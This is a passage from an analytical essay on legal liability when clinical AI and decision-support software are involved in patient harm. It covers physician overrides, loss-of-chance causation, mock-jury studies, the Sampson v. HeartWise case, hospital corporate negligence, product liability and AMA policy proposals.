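- Chance that a flagged woman has cancer: 9 / 98 = about 9%

Berz uses the example to show how badly doctors overestimate what a positive result means. But it also shows that a radiologist who disagrees with a flag on such a test is usually right, even if the test is better than she is at finding cancer. A radiologist who dismissed every flag would be right 91% of the time but would miss nine cancers. The override alone is therefore poor evidence that she was careless, and a court needs to know how she reached her view.

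She does accept that a clinician can have a duty to follow the tool, but only if it has regulatory approval, a body such as NICE has endorsed it, it suits the patient, and the clinician can understand in clinical terms why it made its recommendation. A doctor who departs from the advice under those conditions has to justify the decision. Evidence of bias in the training data could be a reason, as could something about the patient that the tool was never designed to handle, but general unease about AI isn't enough.

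The contrary view is that clinicians have a duty to use a tool once it is proven. Berz quotes Michael Froomkin, Ian Kerr and Joelle Pineau, who predicted in 2019 that once machines are demonstrably better at diagnosis, malpractice law "will require the use of the superior technology" in some fields. They worried that doctors who must always defer to the machine would lose the skill to notice its mistakes.

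In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), Washington State's Supreme Court held two eye doctors negligent for not giving a woman in her early thirties a simple pressure test for glaucoma, although the profession didn't routinely test people under forty. In *Marriott v West Midlands*, a 1999 English case that Berz cites, a family doctor had not sent a man with a head injury back to hospital. The risk of a serious bleed was small, but the court found that the harm would be so grave that leaving him at home was indefensible. A judge could easily reason the same way about a doctor who ignored a cheap AI tool that would have picked up the bleed.

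*Helling* remains an unusual decision. The pressure test was quick and harmless, but an AI flag can lead to a biopsy, and in the screening example ten out of eleven women who had one didn't need it. Both sides still expect that ignoring some AI tools will eventually be negligent, but they disagree about whether good performance figures are enough or a professional body must endorse the tool first. Berz seems right about the endorsement, because a doctor on a night shift can't evaluate a vendor's validation study, and it would be unfair to blame her for not acting on it.

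Berz's demand for an explanation is harder to defend. The heat maps and similar aids she has in mind are approximations, and they can look convincing when the model is wrong. Doctors also prescribe drugs whose workings nobody fully understands, because trials have shown that patients do better on them. If a good randomised trial showed that patients lived longer when doctors followed a tool's advice, that would be a better reason to follow it than any heat map. Berz replies that drug trials have to meet clear standards which the approval of medical AI does not yet match. She may be right, but her objection is to the quality of the evidence, and better trials would answer it without explaining individual outputs. Doctors do need a warning when a patient is unlike those on whom the tool was tested. Berz proposes that interfaces show this warning, which would be more useful in court than most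 explanations.

### Proving that the delay did the damage

Claims about delay often fail on causation, because the disease might have done the same damage without the delay. How hard causation is to prove depends partly on how the court frames the question. In the meningitis case, the woman's lawyer could use the invented figures to argue that 90% of promptly treated patients keep their hearing, so she probably would have kept hers. Courts often accept this reasoning. The hospital's lawyer would answer that most patients who go deaf after such a delay would have gone deaf anyway. The hospital's statistic is the better one because it covers only patients who, like her, lost their hearing.

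Patients whose chances were already poor lose whichever way the question is asked. In *Herskovits v. Group Health Cooperative of Puget Sound* (1983), also from the Supreme Court of Washington State, both sides agreed to assume for the appeal that the health provider had negligently missed a man's cancer at his first visit. The late diagnosis reduced his chance of surviving five years from 39% to 25%, and he died.

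Under the usual all-or-nothing rule, his family gets nothing because he had a 61% chance of dying even with good care. The loss-of-a-chance doctrine instead treats the reduced probability of survival as the injury. The delay cut his chance of survival by 14 percentage points, so under a proportional rule, as Casebriefs' *Herskovits v. Group Health Coop* explains, the family would receive 14% of full damages. If full damages were $1 million, they would get $140,000.

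A majority of the judges let the family's claim go ahead, but for different reasons. According to *Loss-of-chance Doctrine in Washington*, the test in the lead opinion was whether the negligence had been a substantial factor in the death, while the concurring judges preferred the proportional approach. A later opinion published by Washington Courts notes that no opinion in the case won five votes. The dissent took the traditional view that a doctor's mistake can't have caused the death of someone who would probably have died anyway. Roubik, in *Recovery for "Loss of Chance" in a Wrongful Death Action*, thought that neither opinion in the family's favour had solved the problem of causation, and that courts should openly accept a weaker standard of proof and scale the damages to match.

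It is worth checking whether 14% is the right amount. Take a thousand patients like Mr Herskovits, all diagnosed late:

- Survivors with prompt diagnosis: 390
- Survivors with late diagnosis: 250
- Deaths that the delay caused: 390 − 250 = 140
- Deaths in total: 1,000 − 250 = 750
- Share of the deaths that the delay caused: 140 / 750 = 18.7%

If all thousand patients, including survivors, could claim 14% of the value of a life, the provider would pay for exactly 140 deaths. But survivors seldom sue over a risk that didn't harm them. If only the 750 bereaved families claim 14% each, the provider pays for 105 deaths, which is 35 too few. Each family would need to receive 18.7% to make up the difference.

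The all-or-nothing rule can also make a provider pay too much. If the delay had cut survival from 80% to 30%, 700 of the thousand patients would have died, 500 of them because of the delay. Each of the 700 families could show that the delay probably caused the death, so the provider would pay in full for 200 deaths it did not cause.

In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), the House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom, reached the opposite result from *Herskovits* on almost the same facts. Malcolm Gregg's doctor told him that a lump under his arm was harmless. It was a lymphoma, and he didn't get the right diagnosis for another nine months. The delay reduced his chance of a cure, which the court took to mean surviving ten years without the disease, from 42% to 25%. The judges decided by three votes to two to award him nothing for the lost chance.

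Lord Nicholls, dissenting, wrote that losing a 45% prospect of recovery is as real a loss as losing a 55% one, which is hard to disagree with. But Baroness Hale, in the majority, said that a rule awarding damages in proportion to the lost chance would have to apply to everybody. Patients who can now prove that negligence probably caused their injury, and who receive full damages, would have them cut to 60% or 70%. Gregg was also still alive some ten years after he first showed the doctor the lump, which made it hard to say what he had lost.

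Washington State has since extended the doctrine to patients who survive. In *Mohr v. Grantham* (Owens, 2011), the court allowed a claim by a woman whom a stroke had left permanently disabled, and who claimed that negligent treatment had cost her a chance of a better outcome. The woman with meningitis could bring such a claim there, but her chance fell by only 6 percentage points. On damages of $1 million she would get $60,000, which might not cover her expert witnesses. Critics of the doctrine also ask why doctors should pay for harm that they probably didn't cause when other professionals, such as lawyers, don't have to.

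Software might make loss-of-chance claims easier to bring. A risk model that recalculates a patient's score every hour leaves a series of dated probabilities, which is close to the evidence such a claim needs. The scores describe groups of similar patients, and a model may be badly calibrated, but most patients in delay cases have had much less evidence.

This depends on somebody keeping the scores. Berz argues that if a hospital had a duty to preserve a record and didn't, an English court may draw inferences against it. She relies on a case in which an employer had failed to carry out required noise tests, and the court therefore took a more favourable view of the evidence of a man who said the noise had damaged his hearing. In another case, a patient's similar argument about a missing call log failed because nobody had been obliged to keep it. The European Union's AI Act requires organisations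 that use high-risk systems to keep the automatic logs for at least six months, but many patients wouldn't have found a lawyer by then.

### What mock jurors do

In the United States a jury often decides whether a doctor met the standard of care, and jurors may not reason like Price, Gerke and Cohen. Tobia and colleagues tested this in March 2020 by giving each of 2,000 American adults one of four versions of the ovarian cancer story. The AI recommended either the standard dose or one five times as large, and the physician accepted or rejected the recommendation. The patient was harmed in every version. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,202 Americans in 2023 and reported it in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*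 (2026).

| Physician's decision | Mean rating, 2020 | Mean rating, 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Followed advice to give the standard dose | 5.77 | 5.45 |
| Followed advice to give the unusual dose | 5.09 | 5.16 |
| Rejected advice to give the unusual dose | 4.55 | 5.03 |
| Rejected advice to give the standard dose | 3.87 | 4.74 |

Participants in the 2020 study thought slightly better of a physician who gave five times the normal dose on the AI's advice than of one who ignored the advice and gave the normal dose. They leaned against the traditional view, which is that a physician risks liability by accepting the unusual dose, not by rejecting it. They did care about standard care, but they gave the AI's advice at least as much weight.

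Tacconelli and colleagues describe the second experiment as a replication, and the four ratings did stay in the same order, but the differences between them shrank a lot. In 2020, a physician who rejected the AI's advice to give the standard dose scored 1.9 points lower than one who followed it. By 2023, the gap had fallen to 0.7 points, and the two ratings for the unusual dose were too close to tell apart. People may have become less impressed by AI after using it, or the samples may have differed.

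The later study also included 248 German doctors, because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. The doctors were more lenient than the public, and rated accepting the AI's advice at about 6 out of 7 whether or not the dose was standard. A physician who accepts AI advice may therefore have even less to fear from a German expert than from an American jury.

In a 2025 *NEJM AI* study by Michael Bernstein and Grayson Baird of Brown University, a radiologist misses something on a scan and the patient goes without treatment, which is closer to delayed care than chemotherapy dosing is. One group of 652 people read about a missed brain bleed that caused irreversible damage, and another group of 682 read about a missed lung cancer that killed the patient. The researchers varied what participants learned about the AI and asked whether the radiologist had met the duty of care.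 They counted a "no" as siding with the plaintiff. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the results for every version.

| What participants learned | Sided with plaintiff, brain bleed | Sided with plaintiff, lung cancer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No AI involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
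| AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI flagged it, and 50% of its flags are false alarms | 48.8% | 73.1% |

The radiologist missed the abnormality in every scenario. When the AI had flagged it, the share siding with the plaintiff was 16.6 percentage points higher for the brain bleed and 13.5 points higher for the cancer than when no AI was used. When the AI had missed it too, the share fell little or not at all. A hospital that buys such a tool therefore worsens its radiologists' legal position when they disagree with it, and doesn't reliably improve that position when both are wrong.

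Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that telling participants about the AI's error rates made them less likely to side against the radiologist. The effect was clear in the brain bleed case. In the lung cancer case the drops were 7.1 and 5.6 points, and with only about 136 people in each version, differences of that size could easily arise by chance. A defence lawyer therefore shouldn't count on evidence of the AI's false-alarm rate to win a cancer case.

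Baird and his colleagues suggest that the error rates reminded people that AI is imperfect. That makes sense for the tool whose flags were wrong half the time, but less so for the one whose all-clears were wrong only 1% of the time, because that figure makes the AI sound excellent. Participants may have reasoned that if such a good tool missed the bleed, the bleed must have been very hard to see. They would have been reading too much into the number, because if 2 in 100 scans show a bleed, a useless program that cleared every scan would be wrong in only 2% of its all-clears.

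In a 2026 study in *Nature Health*, the same group tested whether the radiologist's working routine made a difference. The 282 participants considered the same missed bleed, which the AI had again flagged. About 75% found a breach of the duty of care if the radiologist had read the scan once, and 53% did if the radiologist had read it twice and missed the bleed both times. The second figure is close to the 56.3% found in the earlier study when no AI was used, so a second reading seems to remove most of the extra blame for disagreeing with the AI. AJMC (2026) notes that nobody knows whether a second reading would also help when the AI has missed the abnormality.

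These findings fit an older problem, hindsight bias. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who observed that once someone has pointed out an abnormality on a scan, jurors can see it too and find it hard to forgive a trained specialist for missing it. The defence can normally answer that nobody had pointed it out at the time. If an AI flagged the abnormality, the defence can't say that, and the plaintiff's lawyer can show the jury the mark.

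### What a short story can't tell you about a trial

Every participant in these experiments read about a patient who had been harmed. In the chemotherapy stories where the physician rejected the AI's advice, the advice was right, and in the radiology stories, every flag the radiologist dismissed was a true one. The experiments therefore measure how participants judge doctors who override the machine and turn out to be wrong. Radiologists also dismiss false alarms, but those cases don't reach juries, and participants weren't told about any.

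The experiments also did not ask participants to decide causation, so a participant who "sided with the plaintiff" had decided only one of the four elements of malpractice. Tacconelli and colleagues told participants that the physician's decision had caused the patient's decline and that only its reasonableness was in dispute. Bernstein and Baird asked participants only about the duty of care. In a real case about a late cancer diagnosis, the defence would bring an expert to testify that the patient would probably have died anyway, and in a state with an all-or-nothing rule, that testimony could end the claim.

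A real jury hears experts from both sides and deliberates, whereas these participants read a few paragraphs and answered a question. That may be why 56% of them sided against the radiologist in the brain bleed case even without any AI, although American doctors win most malpractice cases that go to a verdict. The comparisons between versions of the case are more trustworthy than the percentages. It is reasonable to believe that a dismissed AI flag hurts the defence, but not that a radiologist who dismissed one has a 73% chance of losing. Most claims settle before trial, though Tobia and colleagues point out that lawyers consider what a jury would do when they settle.

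### Defensive medicine

Doctors may change their behaviour because of these risks long before courts settle the law. Bernstein told Bettelheim that he worries about defensive medicine, in which clinicians order scans and tests mainly to protect themselves. In the screening example, 98 women in a thousand are flagged and 89 of them are healthy. A radiologist who is confident about 60 of the healthy women could send them home. If she believes a jury will punish her for any flag she wrongly dismisses, she will call back all 98, and the 60 will go through more tests and some frightening weeks. Those tests also take up appointments that other patients are waiting for.

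*Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* surveyed 65 radiologists who read scans remotely with an AI tool that looks for bleeding in the brain. About a third (32.3%) were concerned about their legal vulnerability when they overrode the tool, and 30.8% agreed that frequent false alarms made them second-guess their decisions. The survey was small, but it is a bad sign that fewer radiologists (20%) agreed that the tool improved the quality of care than worried about the legal risk of overriding it.

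Following the software's recommendation isn't always the safest course, even for a doctor who thinks only of lawsuits. Tobia and colleagues point out that her risk depends on both the patient's chance of harm and how a jury would react. Suppose a physician is fairly sure the software is wrong to recommend waiting. To use invented numbers, if she waits, the patient has a 10% chance of serious harm, and a jury would blame her for it 30% of the time. If she overrides the software and treats at once, the chance of harm falls to 4%, but a jury would blame her 60% of the time. The chance that the patient is harmed and a jury would blame her is therefore 3% if she waits and 2.4% if she treats.

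- Risk of losing a lawsuit if she waits: 0.10 × 0.30 = 3.0%
- Risk of losing a lawsuit if she treats: 0.04 × 0.60 = 2.4%

A doctor with good grounds for thinking that the software is wrong is safer overriding it, even though jurors are twice as hard on her for doing so, because overriding makes harm less likely and a patient who isn't harmed doesn't sue. She should usually act on those grounds and write them down, and current law gives her less reason to do otherwise than the headlines about mock juries suggest. This reasoning doesn't hold if she has only a vague doubt, because then overriding doesn't reduce the chance of harm by much.

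NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice* reports that on 9 November 2026 the American Medical Association's delegates adopted a policy of seeking laws to protect physicians who choose not to use an AI tool or who decline to follow its recommendation. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) says the association also wants to protect physicians when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient, with liability falling on vendors and sometimes on hospitals.

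Depending on how legislators draft them, such laws could protect a doctor whether she follows the tool or overrides it. That would end defensive testing, but it would also remove much of the legal incentive to think hard about doubtful cases. Berz's rule seems better for patients. A doctor could disagree with a well-proven tool if she had a clinical reason, but she would still be liable if she dismissed a true warning without looking at the scan.

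Developers, like doctors, can act defensively to protect themselves from liability. Chan (2026), in *Optimal Medical Liability for AI*, an economist's comparison of possible liability rules, calls this "algorithmic defensive design" and points out that developers shape both the recommendations and the record on which later liability depends. A company that feared lawsuits over missed bleeds could set its software to flag anything remotely suspicious. The record would then hardly ever show the software missing a bleed, but the radiologist would have to dismiss dozens of false alarms a day, each of which could be used as evidence against her.

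## When do the hospital and the developer answer for the harm?

A doctor can defend a decision only if she made it. The hospital decides how much freedom she has to disagree with the software, and the developer decides what the software can recognise. Patients still tend to sue the doctor, because malpractice law has a settled standard of care for doctors but not for companies that write medical software. In May 2023 the Supreme Court of Alabama ruled on one of the few cases in which a patient's family tried to hold the developer responsible too.

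### Sampson v. HeartWise

Joshua Sampson was 29 when he went to have his heart checked. His father had died at 56 of a congenital heart defect, and the family wanted to know whether they had inherited it. His sister, a nurse, recommended a clinic in Albertville, Alabama. Two family doctors, William Nixon and Jeffrey Saylor, owned the clinic through a company called Isaac Health and ran a screening program licensed from HeartWise, a company in Austin, Texas.

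The judges write in FindLaw's *Alicia Marie Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation* that the clinic's staff gave Sampson the full set of tests on 21 August 2015, including an ECG and a limited ultrasound of the heart's main pumping chamber. The staff sent the measurements to Austin, where HeartWise employees entered them into software that marked each result "normal" or "abnormal". No doctor at HeartWise reviewed the report. Saylor testified that nobody interpreted the ultrasound film before Sampson died, according to a footnote in Justia's *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al*. The report still put the ultrasound data in the normal range because the software needed only the measurements.

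On 18 September a nurse practitioner went through the report with Sampson and his mother. She advised him to lose weight, exercise and stop using tobacco. According to his mother, he asked whether he was healthy and could go on and live his life, and the nurse practitioner said yes. Seventeen days later he collapsed while working on a construction project at home and died the same day. A private autopsy found that he had hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a thickening of the heart muscle, which had fatally disturbed his heart rhythm.

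The software was probably not AI in the current sense. The judges describe a program that applied fixed protocols from a cardiac screening centre, and they never call it AI, although the family's complaint mentioned HeartWise's advertising about "proprietary algorithms". The ruling still matters for AI because a company that sells a machine-learning model can put the same terms in its licence.

Sampson's widow, Alicia, sued for wrongful death, alleging fraud and negligence. The trial judge rejected her whole case without a trial. The Supreme Court reversed about half of that ruling.

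| Defendant | Fraud | Negligence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HeartWise | Goes ahead | Dismissed |
| Isaac Health | Dismissed | Goes ahead |
| Drs Nixon and Saylor | Not alleged | Goes ahead |

The negligence theory against the clinic and its doctors survived on procedural grounds. The trial judge should not have dismissed it, because they had never asked him to. The Supreme Court didn't consider whether they had been careless.

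The fraud theory against HeartWise concerned its website. Sampson's mother testified that the family had looked at the site together before booking. She said he would have gone on his sister's recommendation alone, but the court held that a jury could find the website had helped persuade him. The judges did not decide whether the advertising was false or whether it led to his death, because HeartWise had not raised either point in the lower court. The clinic had only displayed HeartWise's sign and brochures in its waiting room, where Sampson saw them after arriving for his appointment.

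HeartWise defeated the negligence theory partly by relying on its licence agreement. Under the agreement, HeartWise processes reports, while the clinic "retains final decision-making authority with respect to patient care". Alicia Sampson's lawyers compared HeartWise to a company whose vending machine had electrocuted a child at a hotel. In that case, the same court had let a jury consider whether the company, which had agreed with the hotel to keep the machine safe, also owed a duty to its guests.

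The judges accepted that a mistake in a HeartWise report could foreseeably injure a patient. But given how the agreement divided the work, they saw only two mistakes that HeartWise could have made: entering the data wrongly and using inaccurate protocols. The widow had alleged neither, instead accusing the company of misreading the tests, missing the disease and failing to refer her husband to a cardiologist. The court held that reading the tests, diagnosing the disease and making referrals were the doctors' work.

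Her own experts further weakened her case against HeartWise. The cardiologist Joseph Salloum testified that the program suited people in their fifties and that the clinic should never have put a 29-year-old through it. He said repeatedly that he was not criticising HeartWise.

The court's last and most troubling reason was that HeartWise could not be at fault because the widow was complaining about diagnosis and treatment. The judges reasoned that Alabama's malpractice statute governs such complaints, and both sides agreed that HeartWise was not a health care provider under that statute. On that reasoning, a developer can escape malpractice law because it isn't a health care provider, and ordinary negligence law because the mistake was medical.

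HeartWise also argued that its software was like an X-ray, which a doctor orders and then interprets. Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto (2025), in *Establishing new boundaries for medical liability*, reject that comparison for decision-support software in general. They argue that an X-ray or an ECG captures the state of the patient, whereas decision support combines the patient's data with medical knowledge to produce a recommendation that a doctor could follow without thinking further. HeartWise's program was simple, but a column of results marked "normal" already includes some interpretation.

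Bettelheim overstates the protection the developer got from the licence clause that left final medical decisions to doctors. Bettelheim reports that the developer escaped liability because of this clause, but omits that the fraud theory survived. The ruling leaves room for a patient to claim that a developer's protocols were inaccurate, provided she pleads it and finds an expert to testify to it. Such a clause would also do little to protect the developer in the meningitis case, where the software blocked the physician's decision.

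### What a hospital owes its patients

Salloum blamed the clinic for choosing the wrong program for the patient. Hospitals make the same kind of choice for thousands of patients at once. In many American states, a hospital owes certain duties directly to patients, separate from its vicarious liability for employees. Breaching these duties is called corporate negligence.

The doctrine goes back to *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital* (1965). An 18-year-old broke his leg playing football, a doctor put on a cast that was too tight, and the staff did too little as his toes turned dark. He lost the leg below the knee. The Supreme Court of Illinois upheld a verdict against the hospital itself, and allowed the jury to treat the hospital's own rules as evidence of what it should have done. In *Thompson v. Nason Hospital* (1991), Pennsylvania's highest court said a hospital has a duty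 to keep its facilities and equipment safe, select competent doctors, oversee the care they give, and adopt and enforce adequate policies.

Clinical software is equipment, and a hospital's rule for using its output is a policy. Two hospitals can buy the same allergy score, and one can use it to show a warning while the other uses it to block the order. If the block leaves a patient without an antibiotic for four hours, the developer supplied the score, but the hospital chose to let it block orders.

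*AI liability*, in Becker's Hospital Review, proposes that hospitals should answer for how they select a tool, test it on their own patients, fit it into daily work and train staff to use it. They should then watch for declining accuracy and test again after any significant update. Local testing matters because even a widely used tool can perform poorly. Cognizant's *Who is accountable when clinical AI gets it wrong?* (2026) cites an outside evaluation in which a widely used sepsis model from Epic missed 67% of the patients who had sepsis. The FDA had not cleared the model, so the hospitals were the only check on it before it reached patients. A big teaching hospital could have found the problem in its own records, but a rural hospital with two IT staff probably couldn't. A court should expect less of the rural hospital, though even a small hospital can ask the vendor for results from a similar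 one.

American judges have a rough test for whether a precaution was worth taking. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a runaway barge, Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a defendant is negligent for skipping a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. In the earlier invented example of a hard stop, 100 blocked orders led to 2.5 serious harms when release was slow and 0.5 when a pharmacist answered within minutes. Suppose a hospital's software blocks 100 orders a year at night, each serious harm costs $500,000, and a second night pharmacist costs $200,000.

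- Harms avoided each year: 2.5 − 0.5 = 2
- Value of avoiding them: 2 × $500,000 = $1 million
- Cost of avoiding them: $200,000

The hospital is negligent on these figures if it leaves one pharmacist covering two sites. It would also have to explain why it didn't try something cheaper, such as releasing urgent antibiotics automatically if nobody answers within ten minutes. It would struggle to argue that the delays were unforeseeable, because the Philadelphia trial reported similar ones in 2010.

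A mandatory protocol strengthens a claim against the hospital because it removes the hospital's best defence, that a trained professional was there to catch the software's mistakes. If Adam Hart had obeyed the charge nurse and the dialysis patient's lungs had filled with fluid, her lawyer could have challenged the nurse's instruction, for which the hospital would be vicariously liable. The lawyer could also have challenged the policy, if it required fluids for every flagged patient with no exception for kidney failure.

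The hospital would reply that its system was officially advisory, much as UC Davis disputed Melissa Beebe's account of its sepsis rules. A lawsuit would depend heavily on whether the system was advisory in practice, and the wording of the manual wouldn't settle that. A good lawyer would ask what happened to the last nurse who refused to follow the system, and how long it took her to reach a doctor.

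A hospital can make a protocol mandatory in practice without formally requiring it. Giorgetti and colleagues imagine a clinic that installs an accurate diagnostic system, has its doctors review the output, and then gives them more patients because reviewing takes less time. Most of the doctors would end up approving whatever the system produced. If a patient is harmed, the doctor who approved the output becomes a "liability sponge", taking the blame for a workflow that the clinic designed. Under American law, this would be a fairly straightforward corporate negligence claim, because the clinic set the pace and could have calculated from its appointment schedule how many minutes each review would get.

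Protocols can also protect hospitals. New York has required its hospitals to have sepsis protocols since 2013, after 12-year-old Rory Staunton died of an infection that an emergency department had missed. A New York hospital that left sepsis care entirely to individual judgment would be breaking the rules. So a patient gains little by showing only that a protocol was mandatory. She needs to show that it had no workable exception, or that the hospital had signs it was causing problems and kept using it.

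Legislators have begun to put some of this into law. California has passed a law requiring health facilities to ensure that clinicians keep their independent judgment when using clinical AI, according to KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care*. In *What To Expect From Calif.'s Incoming Health AI Laws*, Pitts and Hennessy (2026) interpret the state's new laws as making hospitals and clinics, along with developers, responsible for AI used in patient care.

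### Suing the developer

Many patients who bring a product liability claim don't have to prove carelessness, but those who bring one against a developer must first persuade the court that software is a product.

American courts have often refused to treat information as a product. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a man released before trial allegedly killed a woman's son, and she sued over the algorithm that New Jersey judges used when deciding whether to release defendants. A federal appeals court held that the algorithm was not a product under the state's law. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), by contrast, a federal judge in Florida let product claims over a chatbot go ahead after a 14-year-old's suicide, but only to the extent that they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed.

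That distinction should help patients when software has blocked their care. The woman with meningitis is complaining about a lock and how it worked, not about anything the software told her doctor. *Lowe v. Cerner* (2022) offers some precedent, because a federal appeals court allowed a claim that a hospital ordering system's confusing screen had misled staff about what they had scheduled.

English law is less promising. According to *Doctors, Bots And The Buck* (Phillips, 2026), software on its own does not count as a product under the Consumer Protection Act 1987. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, took the view in a consultation paper that the Act would cover AI built into an object such as a smart fridge. A patient could therefore use the Act if the faulty model was inside an infusion pump, but probably not if it ran on the hospital's server. The law isn't entirely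 settled, and the Law Commission plans to review it.

Another obstacle is the learned intermediary rule, which American courts developed for prescription drugs. A manufacturer that adequately warns the doctor does not have to warn the patient, because the doctor is supposed to weigh the risks on the patient's behalf. Developers have a reasonable case for the same protection where their software only advises. But the rule covers failures to warn and generally doesn't bar claims about bad design. The warning also has to reach the doctor, who may never see a list of known weaknesses that the vendor sent to the hospital's IT department. The rule makes little sense when the software imposes a hard stop, because even a perfectly informed doctor couldn't have released the drug.

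Developers can also argue that the clinician's failure to override was a superseding cause, a later act that frees them from liability. (California's legislature passed a rule on this point, but the governor vetoed it.)

Federal law blocks, or "preempts," some state-law claims against device makers. *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) concerned a catheter that burst in a man's artery. The FDA had given the catheter premarket approval, its most demanding review, so the Supreme Court held that patients could not use state law to impose safety requirements that differed from the FDA's or added to them. A patient can still sue if the maker broke the FDA's own requirements.

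Most medical AI gets no such protection. Manufacturers bring nearly all AI devices to market through an easier route, usually by showing that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Court let most claims over such devices proceed. Software that the FDA never reviewed, like Epic's sepsis model, has even less claim to protection. A patient therefore has the weakest case against the software that regulators examined most thoroughly. The argument for this result, which can look perverse to the patient, is that the FDA considers everyone who might benefit from a device, while a jury sees only the person it hurt.

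### Proving that a model is defective

A wrong output doesn't prove a defect. A screening tool that catches 90% of cancers may be working as its makers intended when it misses one. In many states, a woman whose cancer it missed would have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have avoided her injury. This can be harder to show for a neural network than for a ladder, where an expert can point to a stronger rung. The expert may have to train a better model, or at least show that someone else had one, and then show that it would have been right about this patient without making more mistakes on others.

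That work requires the version of the model used that day, the inputs it received and some information about the training data. The developer may have updated the model several times since, and will probably call the rest a trade secret. Only a patient with a very large claim is likely to find experts willing to do it.

A rule is much easier to challenge when its flaw is visible. An expert can see in the allergy software's settings how much weight it gives a childhood rash, and the alternative design would score the rash below a life-threatening reaction.

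The fraud theory in *Sampson* avoids most of this trouble because a lawyer can compare what a company promised with what its product did, without examining the model. But it requires the person harmed to have relied on the promise. Sampson's family had read the company's website, whereas a patient who arrives at an emergency department with meningitis will not have read the marketing for the hospital's ordering software. The hospital's buyers will have read it, so the hospital may have a better claim for misrepresentation than the patient does. Public officials can also act. In 2024 the Texas attorney general reached a settlement with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose AI summarised patients' records for hospitals, over the accuracy rates it had advertised.

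In a 2024 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Michelle Mello and Neel Guha of Stanford University reviewed about 800 American court decisions to see how software claims had fared. They found only 51 that concerned physical injuries involving software. Few of those involved AI, so they used cases about ordinary software to predict how courts would treat AI.

The medical cases fell into three groups. In some, patients blamed faults in software, such as ordering systems, that hospitals used to manage care. In others, patients sued doctors for malpractice after the doctors relied on software to make decisions about them. The rest involved software inside devices such as surgical robots, and patients tended to sue everyone involved. Plaintiffs struggled to show exactly what was wrong with the software, and Mello and Guha expect AI to make that harder.

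Fifty-one decisions are a small sample, and most claims settle or never reach a lawyer, so the count tells us little about how often software injures people. But it is hard to reconcile with Martin Hilbert's view that courts around the country are concluding that companies that design and deploy AI are responsible for what it does. Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, was speaking to Bettelheim about AI in general. The evidence is thinner in medicine, where *Sampson* partly supports his view and partly undercuts it.

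Mello and Guha advise hospitals to judge each tool by how likely it is to make mistakes, whether people would notice a mistake in time, how much harm it would do, and how likely an injured patient would be to win compensation. A hard stop at night does badly on the second point because, although the doctor notices the mistake immediately, the only person who can do anything about it isn't answering the phone.

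### Contracts that move the bill

Even when a court finds a developer at fault, the developer may not pay. Its contract with the hospital can include an indemnity clause, in which one side promises to cover the other's losses. In a 2009 article in *JAMA*, Ross Koppel and David Kreda described contracts for electronic records that protected vendors even when they knew about a defect, on the theory that clinicians should catch any software error.

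Suppose that a jury awards $1 million, finds all three parties at fault, and the hospital has agreed to indemnify the developer.

| | Share of fault | Pays without the clause | Pays with the clause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Physician | 20% | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Hospital | 50% | $500,000 | $800,000 |
| Developer | 30% | $300,000 | $0 |

If the physician is an employee, the hospital will usually cover the physician's share too and pay the whole million. The patient receives the same amount either way, since she never signed the contract and it can't reduce her claim. The clause harms future patients, because it removes the developer's financial reason to repair the model, and no one else can repair it.

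These clauses are partly defensible. A hospital that insists on unusual settings should bear the risk of them, and a small developer might not survive one large verdict. Many courts read the clauses narrowly and won't make one party pay for another's negligence unless the wording is clear. But a hospital that accepts full indemnity for the vendor's errors in effect insures a product it can't inspect. Mello and Guha urge hospitals to bargain over these terms before they buy, when they still have some leverage. Vendors commonly limit what a hospital can recover from them, sometimes to a year's fees, so a hospital should read that limit as carefully as the indemnity.

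### What doctors, hospitals and device makers want

In the autumn of 2026, the American Medical Association stepped up a campaign whose targets include indemnity clauses. The AMA (2024) principles for AI already covered liability, but the newer proposals are more specific.

On 13 October the association published a framework for AI agents that perform clinical functions. Kallur explains in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework* that it assigns accountability according to each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. The framework is not binding, but it is a good test of who is responsible. In the meningitis case, the physician had formal authority but no control over the order. The pharmacist had control but did not know that a patient was waiting. The developer may have known that old allergy entries are unreliable. Only the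 hospital met all four criteria, or could have met them if it had looked into the risks.

Later that month the association took a similar approach to liability, dividing it among physicians, developers and health systems and criticizing vendors' indemnification clauses, according to Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*. Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, reports that it argued physicians should not have to be the safeguard against patient harm from AI when so much of the technology's design and use is outside their control.

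Besides protecting physicians who reject AI advice, the policy that the AMA's delegates adopted in November would require AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data. If a hospital, insurer or vendor requires physicians to use an AI product and the product causes a harmful error, the policy would make that organisation responsible. Bettelheim gives an example of what worries the association, in which an AI system makes a plausible recommendation from incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis and the physician cannot check what information it used.

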